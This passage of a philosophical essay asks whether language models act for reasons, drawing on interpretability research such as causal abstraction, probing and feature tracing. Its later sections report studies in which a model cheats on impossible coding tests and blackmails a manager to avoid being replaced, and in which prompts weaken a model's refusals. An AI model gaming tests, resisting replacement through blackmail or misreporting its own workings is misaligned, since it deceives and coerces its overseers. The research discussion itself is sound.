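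Other results are more mixed. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) changed the parameters of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who came to believe the tower was in Rome would normally make the connection in both directions. The edit therefore affected more than a single phrase, but less than we would expect a change of belief to affect.

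Representations in language models also overlap. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic studied Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that redescribe a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. The largest had 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time. One feature responded mainly to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model's responses kept returning to the bridge. But other bridges could also activate this feature.

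This suggests that modularity comes in degrees. If two directions of length 1 are perpendicular, strengthening one doesn't affect a reading along the other. With an overlap of 0.1, a change of 10 along one shifts the reading along the other by 1. A model that stores features in nearly perpendicular directions would be close to modular in this respect, even though every neuron takes part in many features.

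The number of features also depends on how researchers look for them. Williams and colleagues discuss "feature splitting", in which different settings of the autoencoder yield fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones. Many researchers take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true list of features, but Williams and colleagues question whether there is one. Folk psychology has no definitive list of beliefs. Nobody can say whether believing that dogs have fur and believing that poodles have fur are one belief or two, but this has never seemed a reason to deny that people believe these things.

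### When a representation counts as a belief

Some sceptics say that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, and we track the truth as a by-product. A model might likewise track the truth because it helps with prediction. To decide whether a model does, they propose four criteria for belief-like representations. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

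*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model ought to know. This is easy to test but also easy to satisfy by accident. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes that distinguished true from false sentences very well, but none of their sentences contained "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60. The probes had presumably picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

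*Coherence* requires the representation to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. A model that represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this even when they don't know which sentences are true, but a representation of what most Westerners believe may be fairly coherent too, so coherence can't show that a representation tracks truth.

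*Uniformity* means that the model should mark truth in the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023), who found cases in which the direction separating true from false differed between plain statements about cities and negated ones. They regard uniformity as partly a practical requirement, because a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way that is hard for people to read.

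*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. If researchers pushed a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommended taking a newspaper into the rain instead of an umbrella, that would be evidence of use. Use is often harder to test, because what a system does with a belief depends on its aims. For example, a dishonest adviser can deceive people using the same true beliefs that an honest adviser would use to inform them.

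These criteria test something different from propositional modularity. A model could mark truth the same way in every subject and still be unable to lose one belief at a time. It could also store each belief separately but mark truth differently in each subject. The failures so far show that some probes did not find beliefs, which leaves open whether there were any to find. The models tested were also much weaker than current ones. Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because models in 2024 did little except produce text. Models that carry out long tasks as agents produce far more behaviour to interpret in Dennett's way.

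The bigger gap concerns desire. Suppose a model refuses to help someone get into a neighbour's email account because the neighbour hasn't agreed. Explaining the refusal by the model's reasons requires something like a belief about the neighbour and something like an aim that the refusal serves. The four criteria cover only belief, and Chalmers finds no obvious way to extend current probing methods to goals. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he suggests speaking of "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat has when it represents the room as 60 degrees and aims at 70. He argues that even if "belief" and "desire" are crude categories, we will still need to refer to a system's goals and its model of the world to explain what it does. This is a good answer to Churchland, but it doesn't establish that a system acts for reasons, since a thermostat has generalized attitudes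 but can't weigh the cold against other considerations.

The answer may also differ by topic. A language model might have belief-like states about the pieces on an Othello board and none about the causes of inflation, if its answers about inflation change with the wording of the question. Chalmers compares such cases to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. Someone may sincerely say that all honest work deserves equal respect but still talk down to the cleaner, and there may be no definite answer to whether they believe it.

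## How to test a reasons description against a network

Suppose a language model helps people run their websites. It answers some requests with a bare command to paste in, and others with an explanation. Somebody who has read a few hundred of its answers concludes that it gives a bare command because the request is urgent and the user is an expert. This description may only summarize the pattern in the answers. If experts in a hurry tend to write short messages, a model that responded only to message length would give the same answers.

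A reasons description is more than a summary of observed behavior only if it also correctly predicts cases nobody has observed, including those in which someone alters the model's internal state. If the model gives bare commands because of urgency, something inside it should represent urgency, and changing that state alone should change the answer as the description predicts. Researchers can rarely change a single state like this in a brain, but they can set any activation in a network to any value.

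### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives this idea a general mathematical form. It compares two causal models, each a set of variables with rules for how the variables depend on one another. The low-level model is the network, whose variables are its activations. The high-level model is a simple algorithm with variables such as "the request is urgent". The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network, running it and translating the outcome into the algorithm's terms gives the same result as translating the intervention first and running the algorithm with it.

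Beckermann's adder chip shows how such a test works. When the chip adds five and three in binary, a 1 carries into the column worth 8. If an engineer holds that carry line at a low voltage, the output reads 0. Someone who does the same sum on paper and forgets that carry also gets 0.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

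τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network, which includes the choice of input. L_i is the network with that intervention in place. Run gives the values of all the variables when a model runs. The map τ (tau) translates a state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The equation must hold for every intervention that ω can translate, and every value of the algorithm's variables must have a counterpart in the network.

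### A network with two hidden units

Let u be 1 if the request is urgent and 0 if it isn't, and let e be 1 if the user is an expert and 0 if they are a novice. A real model would have to work these out from the text, but this toy network receives them as inputs. It has two hidden units:

s = 2u + e
t = e

The network gives a bare command if s + t is at least 4, and an explanation otherwise. Since s + t = 2u + 2e, only urgent requests from experts reach 4.

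The proposed algorithm has two variables, "the request is urgent" and "the user is an expert", and gives a bare command if both are true. Its outputs match the network's on all four kinds of request, but this doesn't show that the network has separate states for urgency and expertise. A natural first guess is that s stands for urgency and t for expertise. To test the guess about s, researchers can run the network on one request but replace s with its value from another, which is called an interchange intervention. If s stands for urgency, the network should give a bare command when it runs on an expert's non-urgent request with the value of s from an urgent one. The table shows every swap that changes the urgency.

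| Request | s comes from | Algorithm predicts | s + t | Network gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm novice | Urgent novice | Explanation | 2 | Explanation |
| Calm novice | Urgent expert | Explanation | 3 | Explanation |
| Calm expert | Urgent novice | Command | 3 | Explanation |
| Calm expert | Urgent expert | Command | 4 | Command |
| Urgent novice | Calm novice | Explanation | 0 | Explanation |
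| Urgent novice | Calm expert | Explanation | 1 | Explanation |
| Urgent expert | Calm novice | Explanation | 1 | Explanation |
| Urgent expert | Calm expert | Explanation | 2 | Explanation |

The prediction is right for seven of the eight swaps, so the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer, is 87.5 per cent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting an explanation would have given the same score.

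The guess fails once because the unit s also carries some information about expertise. It is higher by 1 for experts, and the urgent novice's s lacks this 1, so the calm expert who receives it ends up with an s + t of 3 instead of 4. The difference s − t is a better candidate for urgency, because it is 2 for every urgent request and 0 for every calm one. To swap the difference without changing t, researchers set s to the other request's difference plus this request's t. In the failed case, s becomes 2 + 1 = 3, s + t becomes 4, and the network gives a bare command. All eight predictions are now right, compared with six for always predicting an explanation, and swaps of expertise also work.

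In the formula, i gives the network the calm expert's request and sets s − t to 2, and ω(i) gives the algorithm the same request and sets "the request is urgent" to true. Both sides of the equation then equal "urgent, expert, bare command".

Urgency in this network is a direction in the space of s and t, not a single unit. Trained networks often represent variables this way too. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Researchers couldn't match the two checks to groups of neurons, but they could match them to directions in a layer after rotating its coordinates.

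A thorough test can take many swaps. If the objects in this task come in three shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs. Replacing the results of both checks at once, with the source input for each chosen separately, gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations. Geiger and colleagues used a program to confirm that the algorithm was an exact abstraction of a network they had built by hand. Large language models are unlikely to match any simple algorithm so exactly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore describes the practical goal as approximate abstraction, with closeness measured by the share of swaps in which the network matches the algorithm.

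### Reading a variable and using it

Suppose the toy network has a third hidden unit, r, which has no connection to the output and is 1 if the message contains the word "please". A probe could read politeness from r without error. If experts in a hurry tend to leave out "please", r would also help predict the answers. But swapping r between two requests never changes the answer, so an explanation that cited politeness would fail whenever it predicted that the swap would change the answer.

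A probe can also read a variable that the network uses but mislead researchers about where it is. In the toy network, s is 0 or 1 for calm requests and 2 or 3 for urgent ones. A probe that checks whether s is at least 2 is therefore always right about urgency, even though swapping s alone does no better than guessing.

Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. The unit r meets the first condition but not the second.

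The third condition matters because agents can act on false reasons, as Othello did. Suppose a user writes "URGENT!!!" as a joke, which puts the website model into the state that stands for urgency, and the model gives a bare command. We would like to say that it mistook the request for an urgent one, but an algorithm with the variable "urgent or jokingly labelled urgent" would fit the model better and imply no mistake. Geiger and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, the network implements the algorithm that fits it perfectly. The simpler algorithm, with the variable "urgent", may still explain more, for example if it predicts better in general, or if the larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it. So a high score on the swaps can't by itself establish that a model acted on a mistaken consideration.

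### Maps that fit anything

The test depends on which translations τ researchers allow. The step from s to s − t was small, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if translations can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm is an abstraction of almost any network.

The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, and that the network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes. It also assumes that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, that different inputs put each layer in different states, and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output. Because each input puts a layer in its own state, a complicated enough map can identify the input from that state and look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can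 put the layer into a state that leads to the predicted answer. The map then contains the algorithm, even if the network does not.

Sutter and colleagues also fitted such maps. In their task, the model had to complete a sentence with the name of the person receiving an object. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, for example, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, whether the giver was the first or the second person named. They tested Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy reached 100 per cent even on models with random parameters, which could not do the task. With linear maps, accuracy on the largest model rose as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

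The problem is older than language models. Hilary Putnam and John Searle each argued that, on a naive account of computation, far too many physical systems would count as carrying out a given computation. Chalmers and others replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. The theorem shows that this causal requirement isn't enough if researchers may divide the system into parts however they like. Researchers who use probes ran into the same difficulty, since a powerful enough probe may learn to compute a property itself instead of finding it in the activations.

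### Many explanations of one small network

Several explanations can also fit the same network without any exotic maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, and they found 85 that did the task perfectly on their own. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations of their neurons as logical steps, an average of about 536 each. The team also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swaps would have the effects each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

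The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

These rival explanations may differ less about reasons than you would expect from the numbers. "One or the other, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" are different ways of computing exclusive or, but both make the answer depend on the same two inputs. If those inputs were two considerations, the explanations would include the same considerations and differ on how the network combined them. A language model's inputs, however, are words, and the model has to work out from them whether a message is urgent. One explanation may therefore include urgency while another includes only message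 length and capital letters.

One response, which Méloux and colleagues take seriously, is to accept several explanations as long as each helps people predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer who wants fewer bare commands, but not for somebody who wants to know whether the model responded to urgency or to capital letters.

### Restrictions on the maps

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as a rotation or the step from s to s − t. The theorem then no longer applies. Linear maps are also a reasonable choice because later parts of a network can easily read information that an earlier part stores linearly. But some small networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's position nonlinearly, in the size of a vector rather than its direction. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy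 on the task, which suggests that even these maps had learned part of the task. They think linear maps may be advisable when researchers have reason to believe that the information is stored linearly, but they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in other cases.

Preferring the simplest explanation helps less. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, this preference still left more than one explanation. They also doubt that researchers should dismiss an entirely different explanation only because it uses one more neuron.

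Testing the map on new kinds of input is more promising. When Sutter and colleagues fitted their flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues consider this kind of generalisation the main difference between a contrived map and one that explains. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by first checking each pair, we expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. Likewise, researchers could fit a map for urgency on messages that contain "urgent" or "ASAP" and then test it on "the sale starts in four minutes". If the swaps still work, a memorised list of words can't explain the result. Researchers could also fit the same kind of map to a network with random parameters and see how much worse it does.

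These precautions rule out many false explanations, but more than one may remain. Two explanations that make the same predictions for every new message tried so far may still make different predictions for the next.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation, and as a good one

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require four things of a mechanistic explanation. It must be about the model itself, not the software around it, such as a keyword filter. It must refer to things that really exist in the model, not just to useful idealisations. It must give the causal steps from input to output without gaps. And it must make predictions that could turn out false. They also require an explanation to match more than the model's outputs. It is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's own, which swaps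 are meant to test.

A mechanistic explanation can include "The model gave a bare command because the request was urgent" if urgency is one of the steps, but it can't include "The model gave a bare command in order to save the user time", at least as it stands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal explanations with explanations by purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood". But people's reasons usually involve a purpose, as when the woman stays at home so that her friend will have company. A mechanistic explanation could include such an aim only by finding a state that represents it and showing what that state does.

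An explanation can meet all four requirements and still be worse than a rival. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two teams who studied the same task and gave explanations of the same model that seemed valid but contradicted each other. To choose between such rivals, they give most weight to simplicity, to success with data that nobody had when the explanation was made, and to being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers

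hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true, and k(E) measures how complex E is.

In the toy network, for example, someone who insists that s stands for urgency could make the claim fit all eight swaps by adding "except when a calm expert receives the s of an urgent novice". That exception explains nothing, and the claim that s − t stands for urgency fits all eight swaps without it.

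Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a trained network contains one ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to uncover. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true decomposition. They would judge ways of dividing up a network by how well each supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and they deny that lower-level mechanisms are more real than higher-level ones. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on what people want to do with it and which concepts they already have.

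If Williams and colleagues are right about levels, an explanation in terms of urgency that passes the test is as legitimate as one in terms of the arithmetic. But accepting several levels doesn't mean accepting every description. For example, "s stands for urgency" and "s − t stands for urgency" predict different answers for the calm expert, and only one prediction is right.

### Whether urgency is the model's reason

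Suppose the explanation in terms of urgency passes, so the swaps work with a linear map, on messages unlike those used to fit it, and much better than on a random network. Urgency then makes a difference to the answer in the sense that List and Menzies require, and it does so through the mechanism. Researchers could also distinguish urgency from something the model registers but doesn't use to produce the answer, such as politeness. If causes are difference-makers, this refutes the redescription thesis about this answer, because the explanation predicts the effects of interventions before anyone makes them.

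Passing such a test doesn't show that urgency is a reason for the model, since Beckermann's adder would pass perfectly and has no reason to output eight. Researchers could look for what the adder lacks by testing a richer algorithm. If the model gives bare commands to save people time, urgency should have a different effect when a bare command would be slower, for instance because the user would paste it into the wrong window. When the command might delete the user's files, that risk should outweigh urgency. And if researchers found a state that represented the aim of saving time and changed it to represent the aim of teaching, an urgent request should no longer lead to a bare command. Each success would make it more plausible that the model weighs urgency rather than merely being triggered by it.

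The test still depends on an assumption by Geiger and colleagues that the inputs and outputs already mean something. They ask only how the states in between acquire their content. Keshet, who denies that anything in a language model has meaning for the model itself, could accept the result of every swap and still reject this assumption. To answer Keshet, one would have to argue that a state's role in the system, together with its connections to the world, is enough to give it meaning.

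## What findings inside language models show about their reasons

Some people reject all talk of a language model's reasons because the model "only multiplies matrices" or "only predicts the next token". On this view, a model that refuses to help someone get into a neighbour's email account does so only because it calculates that "Sorry" is a likely word, not because the neighbour hasn't agreed. This is the elimination thesis applied to machines, and its supporters often think they can know it's true without looking inside the model.

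### The next-token argument

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) gives the most careful version of the argument in *Talking About Large Language Models*. He thinks someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast amount of human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer, as are "the Shire" after "Frodo Baggins returned to" and "little star" after "Twinkle twinkle". The first answer is a fact about the world, the second a fact about a novel and the third part of a rhyme, but the model does the same thing each time.

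Shanahan concludes that a bare language model doesn't really believe anything. A model can assign a high probability to "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" without knowing where Burundi is. He argues that a system has beliefs in the full sense only if it can check them against the world and correct them, which a model that only takes in and produces text can't do. If Shanahan is right, such a model can't act for a reason in the way the woman did when she stayed because she believed that her friend was ill.

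Shanahan is less sure about reasoning, because logic doesn't depend on what a sentence is about. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever those words mean. We trust a program that proves theorems because its internal steps mirror the steps of a valid proof. Shanahan wrote that to trust a language model's own arguments fully, we would have to reverse engineer it and find a mechanism of that kind. So even on his view, part of the question depends on how the model works inside.

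Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, said his earlier writing was about when a word like "belief" is appropriate. He rejected some readers' interpretation that chatbots can't have beliefs because they are just predictors. He said the word becomes more appropriate as a system gains abilities. A robot with a camera can check whether a pot is full of water, which a simple chatbot can't do. A model that runs a program it has written, finds that a test fails and rewrites the program is somewhere in between.

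### Why "only" goes too far

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask where this kind of reduction should stop. If we may describe a model only by what happens inside it, then it doesn't predict tokens either, because it only does arithmetic. They think we can call it a token predictor because its developers adjusted it until it predicted tokens well. But the developers then adjusted it further until it answered questions and gave advice that users liked, so by the same standard it also does those things.

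They compare it to Play-Doh, which started as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once the manufacturer began to improve it as a toy. But they think WD-40 is still just a water displacer, though many people use it as a lubricant, because there is little sign that the company ever reworked it for that purpose.

This is a good answer to anyone who accepts "it predicts tokens" but not "it gives advice". It doesn't show that a model has reasons, since Play-Doh has none. Shanahan can also reply that the extra training only changes the question a little, so that we now ask which words are likely to come next *and* would please the people who rated the model's answers.

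Shanahan's description of a language model as predicting tokens would be true whatever the model did. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. The first can list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg. Saying that both models predict tokens can't explain this difference, just as saying that a deliberate decision and an impulsive one are both neural processes can't explain how they differ.

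Probability theory shows how little the slogan rules out. The probability of any text of n words is a product of next-word probabilities:

P(w_1, …, w_n) = P(w_1) · P(w_2 | w_1) · … · P(w_n | w_1, …, w_(n−1))

The probability of a text is the product of each word's probability given all the words before it. This holds for every way of producing texts, so *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) calls writing a document one token at a time statistically equivalent to generating it whole.

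Suppose a poet always chooses her rhyme first. Six times out of ten she chooses "rabbit" and writes "like a rabbit", and otherwise she chooses "habit" and writes "just a habit". A program that never plans could match her by starting with "like" 60 per cent of the time and "just" the rest of the time, then adding the only ending that fits. Their output would be indistinguishable, so we would have to look inside them to find out which one chose the ending first.

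Calling a language model a next-token predictor doesn't rule out that it acts. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that current models are next-token predictors, but points out that predicting tokens can amount to choosing what to do when a program connects the model to tools and feeds the results back to it.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden steps like the poet's in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They couldn't just ask the model, because it gives a false account even of how it adds two numbers. Instead, they trained a replacement for parts of it, with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the model's neurons. For a given prompt, they traced which features contributed to other features and to the answer. Because the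 replacement only approximates the original model, they then tested their findings on the original.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It might have memorised this answer without working out the state. The trace showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a shortcut working alongside these steps. The researchers then changed the features one group at a time.

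| Change to the model | What it answered |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the Dallas features | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California ones | Sacramento |

The researchers took the California features from the same question about Oakland and substituted them for the Texas features in the Dallas prompt. The model then answered Sacramento, although nothing in the prompt mentions California. This is an interchange intervention like those used to test causal abstraction, and the result is what the two-step description predicts if the model first identifies the state and then its capital.

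The fact that Dallas is in Texas is a good reason to answer "Austin", and the model represents Texas with a pattern of activations. Finding that pattern therefore doesn't show that the model had no reason for its answer. Anyone who says it is only a pattern still has to explain why replacing it with another one makes the model give the capital of California rather than nonsense.

But we can't yet conclude that the model answered "Austin" for this reason. The shortcut may have been enough to produce "Austin" by itself, just as the woman's dislike of trains might have been enough to keep her at home. The swap shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but it doesn't show that the model would have failed without that step. The question also involved no competing considerations to weigh. The finding comes closest to what Shanahan asked for, a mechanism whose steps mirror an inference,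 though the model doesn't rely on that mechanism alone.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are ones where it worked. The result therefore shows that a model can work this way, but it does not establish how often this happens.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

The same researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for words that rhyme with "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then look for one that rhymed.

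These features also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different transition that led to "habit". When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the new word 70 per cent of the time. In the case they examined word by word, the change worked only when made at the line break.

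This goes further than the Dallas result because it involves something like a purpose. "It wrote 'like' in order to end on 'rabbit'" explains a word by a later one that the model had not yet written. The researchers found a state that represents the goal and showed what it does, so a mechanistic explanation can include this purpose. The model still produced "like" because "like" had a high probability, but that probability was high partly because the model already represented "rabbit" as the end of the line.

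It is harder to say whether rhyming was the model's reason for choosing "rabbit". The sound of "it" activated the candidates, as we would expect if rhyming was the reason. A poet who weighs rhyme against other aims would also give it up when the user asks for free verse or when the only rhyme would spoil the meaning. If the "rabbit" features stayed just as active when the user asked for free verse, they would look more like an association between sounds.

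The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they looked at. Their tools may have missed some plans, or the model may sometimes write without planning ahead.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Refusing a request is more clearly an action than naming a capital, and harm is an obvious reason to refuse. Earlier researchers had found a direction in models' activations that controls refusal. In July 2025, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, reported a different direction that represents whether a request is harmful. When they steered models along the harmfulness direction, the models could come to treat harmless requests as harmful. When they steered along the refusal direction, the models tended to refuse outright, but their judgement about harm did not reverse. (A "judgement" here is what the internal state indicates, whether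 or not it counts as a belief.)

Even when nobody changes the activations, a model's tendency to refuse a request may not match its judgement of whether the request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that some prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards weaken its tendency to refuse but don't change its judgement that the request is harmful. Training a model to accept harmful requests also had very little effect on that judgement. In a forum post also called *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, they add that a model may judge a request harmless and refuse it anyway.

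The explanation "It refused because the request was harmful" can be true of one refusal and false of another. Suppose someone asks how to open the jammed lock on their own shed. If the model doesn't represent the request as harmful but refuses anyway, harm wasn't the reason it refused. Perhaps the word "lock" was enough to trigger a refusal. An explanation that mentions only "a direction in activation space" would leave out the difference between this refusal and one that depends on the harmfulness direction.

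A model that registers harm but complies resembles someone who eats the last biscuit while thinking that they shouldn't. Fischer and Ravizza would call such a person receptive to a reason without reacting to it. But a weak-willed person usually also has a reason for what they do, such as the taste of the biscuit, and these results don't show what a model would be weighing against the harm.

Even when a refusal depends on the harmfulness direction, the model may not be refusing for the specific reason we would give. In the email case, that reason is that the neighbour hasn't agreed. If the user explains that the neighbour is his mother, who has forgotten her password and is sitting next to him, a model that refused for this reason should become more willing to help. A model that responds only to a general association between other people's accounts and harm would still refuse.

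### Desperation and cheating

The strongest evidence for internal states that work like motives comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues' study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026). For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over these stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that also appear in neutral text. This gave them one direction in the model's activations for each emotion.

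They then followed the "desperate" direction while the model worked on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. One task was to add up a list of numbers, and the largest test gave the program 0.0001 seconds for 100,000 numbers. Python's built-in function, which is about as fast as the language allows, needs five times as long. But the numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, and the sum of such a list is just

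(number of entries ÷ 2) × (first entry + last entry)

A program that uses this formula passes the tests but gives wrong sums for most other lists. In one session, the "desperate" direction became more active as the model's honest attempts failed and it considered the trick, then less active once the tests passed.

The researchers strengthened or weakened this state to find out whether it affected what the model did. They did the same in a scenario in which the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that the company is about to replace it and that the manager in charge is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. They used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 for this scenario because the final version was too likely to notice that it was a test.

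| Change (strength 0.05) | Cheated at adding up the list | Blackmailed the manager |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 100% | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 100% | 66% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, stronger changes to the "desperate" direction raised the rate of cheating from about 5 per cent to about 70 per cent.

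Desperation can change how much a consideration counts without being a consideration itself. If a student cheats because he is desperate, his reason may be that he will otherwise fail, and his desperation explains why this counted for more than honesty. The results suggest something similar for the model. The facts in its instructions stayed the same, but what it did with them changed a great deal when its desperation changed.

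A result with a different emotion is evidence that the desperation direction doesn't just make the model write about cheating and threats regardless of what it has to gain. When the researchers strongly increased the "angry" direction, the model often told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the manager with. When they increased desperation, it threatened him privately, which still served its apparent goal of saving itself.

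A better experiment would offer the model a trick that doesn't pass the tests. If desperation works by making success count for more, it shouldn't make a useless trick more attractive. Sofroniew and colleagues also say that many other representations probably contribute to these behaviours, so "it cheated out of desperation" would be at most part of the explanation.

### Considerations and surface cues

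All these findings depend on the researchers' labels for internal states. A direction that they call "harmful" might respond to alarming words, in which case a question about how to kill a frozen program would activate it too. The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo*, about a model called OLMo, reports that directions can pick up superficial features of the wording and still score very well on requests like those used to find them. The post also finds that different types of harm don't share a single direction, so "the model registered harm" may describe several states.

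To answer this objection, researchers need to change a message's meaning while keeping nearly all of its wording, and also to reword a message while keeping its meaning. Sofroniew and colleagues made the first kind of change. In one message, a user says that he feels great after taking some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000. In the model's later layers, the "terrified" direction was much more active for the dangerous dose, although the user sounded just as cheerful. There was no clear difference in the early layers, so the model seems to have combined the number with the rest of the message.

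Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, which they had found using an English prompt. In all three languages, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt. An association between English words could not have produced the French and Chinese answers.

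So at least some of these states respond to what a text means, which makes them more plausible as considerations. But a state can have the right meaning and still not work as a reason. For example, the model might register that 8,000 milligrams is dangerous and recommend a pharmacy anyway, because that state had no effect on its answer.

### What artificial changes can show

Putting a state into a model from outside can look like bypassing. If researchers strengthen the refusal direction until a model refuses every request regardless of its content, we learn nothing about its reasons from the refusals. A critic could say the same of the other experiments.

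Whether an altered action is still done for a reason depends on where the change is made. Suppose a hypnotist makes the woman believe that her friend is ill. She then stays at home for a reason, even though nobody has brought her any news. If the hypnotist instead makes her hand open, she puts down her bag for no reason. Replacing Texas with California is like planting the belief, because the model then works out the capital of the state it now represents. Strengthening the refusal direction is more like opening her hand.

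In one experiment, researchers had a model continue a poem that began "There once was a bot named Claude". It would normally have written "Whose responses were never flawed", but when they added the "green" features, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". The change overrode the rhyme, so the sound of "green" doesn't explain why the model ended on it. But the rest of the line still led up to the new ending.

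Motives are harder to classify. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the standard Elo scale, this would raise an even chance of being chosen to about 77 per cent. The model's preference grew although the activity itself was no better. This resembles the effect of a drug that makes everything look attractive, and it doesn't show that the model normally chooses activities for what is good about them.

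The researchers also found that, without steering, activities that activated "blissful" more strongly tended to have higher ratings (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to have lower ones (r = −0.74). The activities themselves therefore partly determine when the state is active. Supporting a claim about the model's ordinary behaviour requires this kind of evidence as well as steering.

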